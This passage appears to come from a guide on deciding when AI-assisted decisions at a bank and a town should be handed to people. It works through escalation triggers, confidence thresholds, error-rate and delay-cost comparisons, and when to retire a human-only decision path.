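The bank should set the trigger on one group of disputes and check it on another, because some of the differences between rows will be due to chance. It also needs to review a few randomly chosen cases where the systems agree, to look for shared mistakes.

Under the sample procedure, the town calls the engineer when the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the evacuation threshold. The town's original trigger was a 20-point gap between the forecasts. A gap that wide doesn't always mean the advice conflicts, because both forecasts may justify evacuation. The original trigger would also miss forecasts of 25% and 12%, which lead to conflicting advice although they are only 13 points apart.

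Fixed confidence levels have a similar weakness. Roitman proposes that a medical AI agent hand a case to a person whenever its chance of success falls below 90%, while an agent that summarises text could wait until its chance falls to 50%. The more serious task deserves more caution, but the right level also depends on who receives the case. If the bank's unaided analysts are wrong in 33% of the cases they receive and delay costs $2,000 an hour, handing over makes sense only when the system's chance of being right is below 64.6%. A 90% trigger would send the analysts many payments that the system is more likely than they are to judge correctly.

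### Retiring the human-only path

The organisation should end the human-only path when, at every delay cost it actually faces, another route is at least as cheap. If an upgrade reduces the bank's AI error rate in disputes from 45% to 35%, the unaided analyst costs less than the AI system only when an hour's delay costs under $1,600, and any queue lowers that threshold. At an error rate of 33%, the analyst is no longer cheaper at any delay cost. The bank should repeat the comparison after every significant change to either system, because earlier disputes only show how the old systems behaved.

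The bank shouldn't drop the human-only process after one bad quarter. With 40 disputes, a measured error rate of 33% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The bank could decide in advance how many disputes it needs before making a change, and have someone other than the analysts or the AI suppliers make that decision. If the law requires a human decision, the bank has to keep a person involved even when the AI system has a lower error rate.

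After retiring the path, the bank could still send a small random share of disputes to unaided analysts. Some of those decisions would be worse than the AI system's, but without them the bank could not tell if people had become the better choice again, for example because fraudsters had learned to fool both systems.

The town will never have enough disputes to decide from error rates alone when to end its human-only path, but it can write down other conditions. The path should end if both suppliers' systems start to account for the current state of the levee, or if the engineer stops doing his practice nights. Someone would still have to inspect the barrier, because the systems can account for a gap only if somebody reports it.
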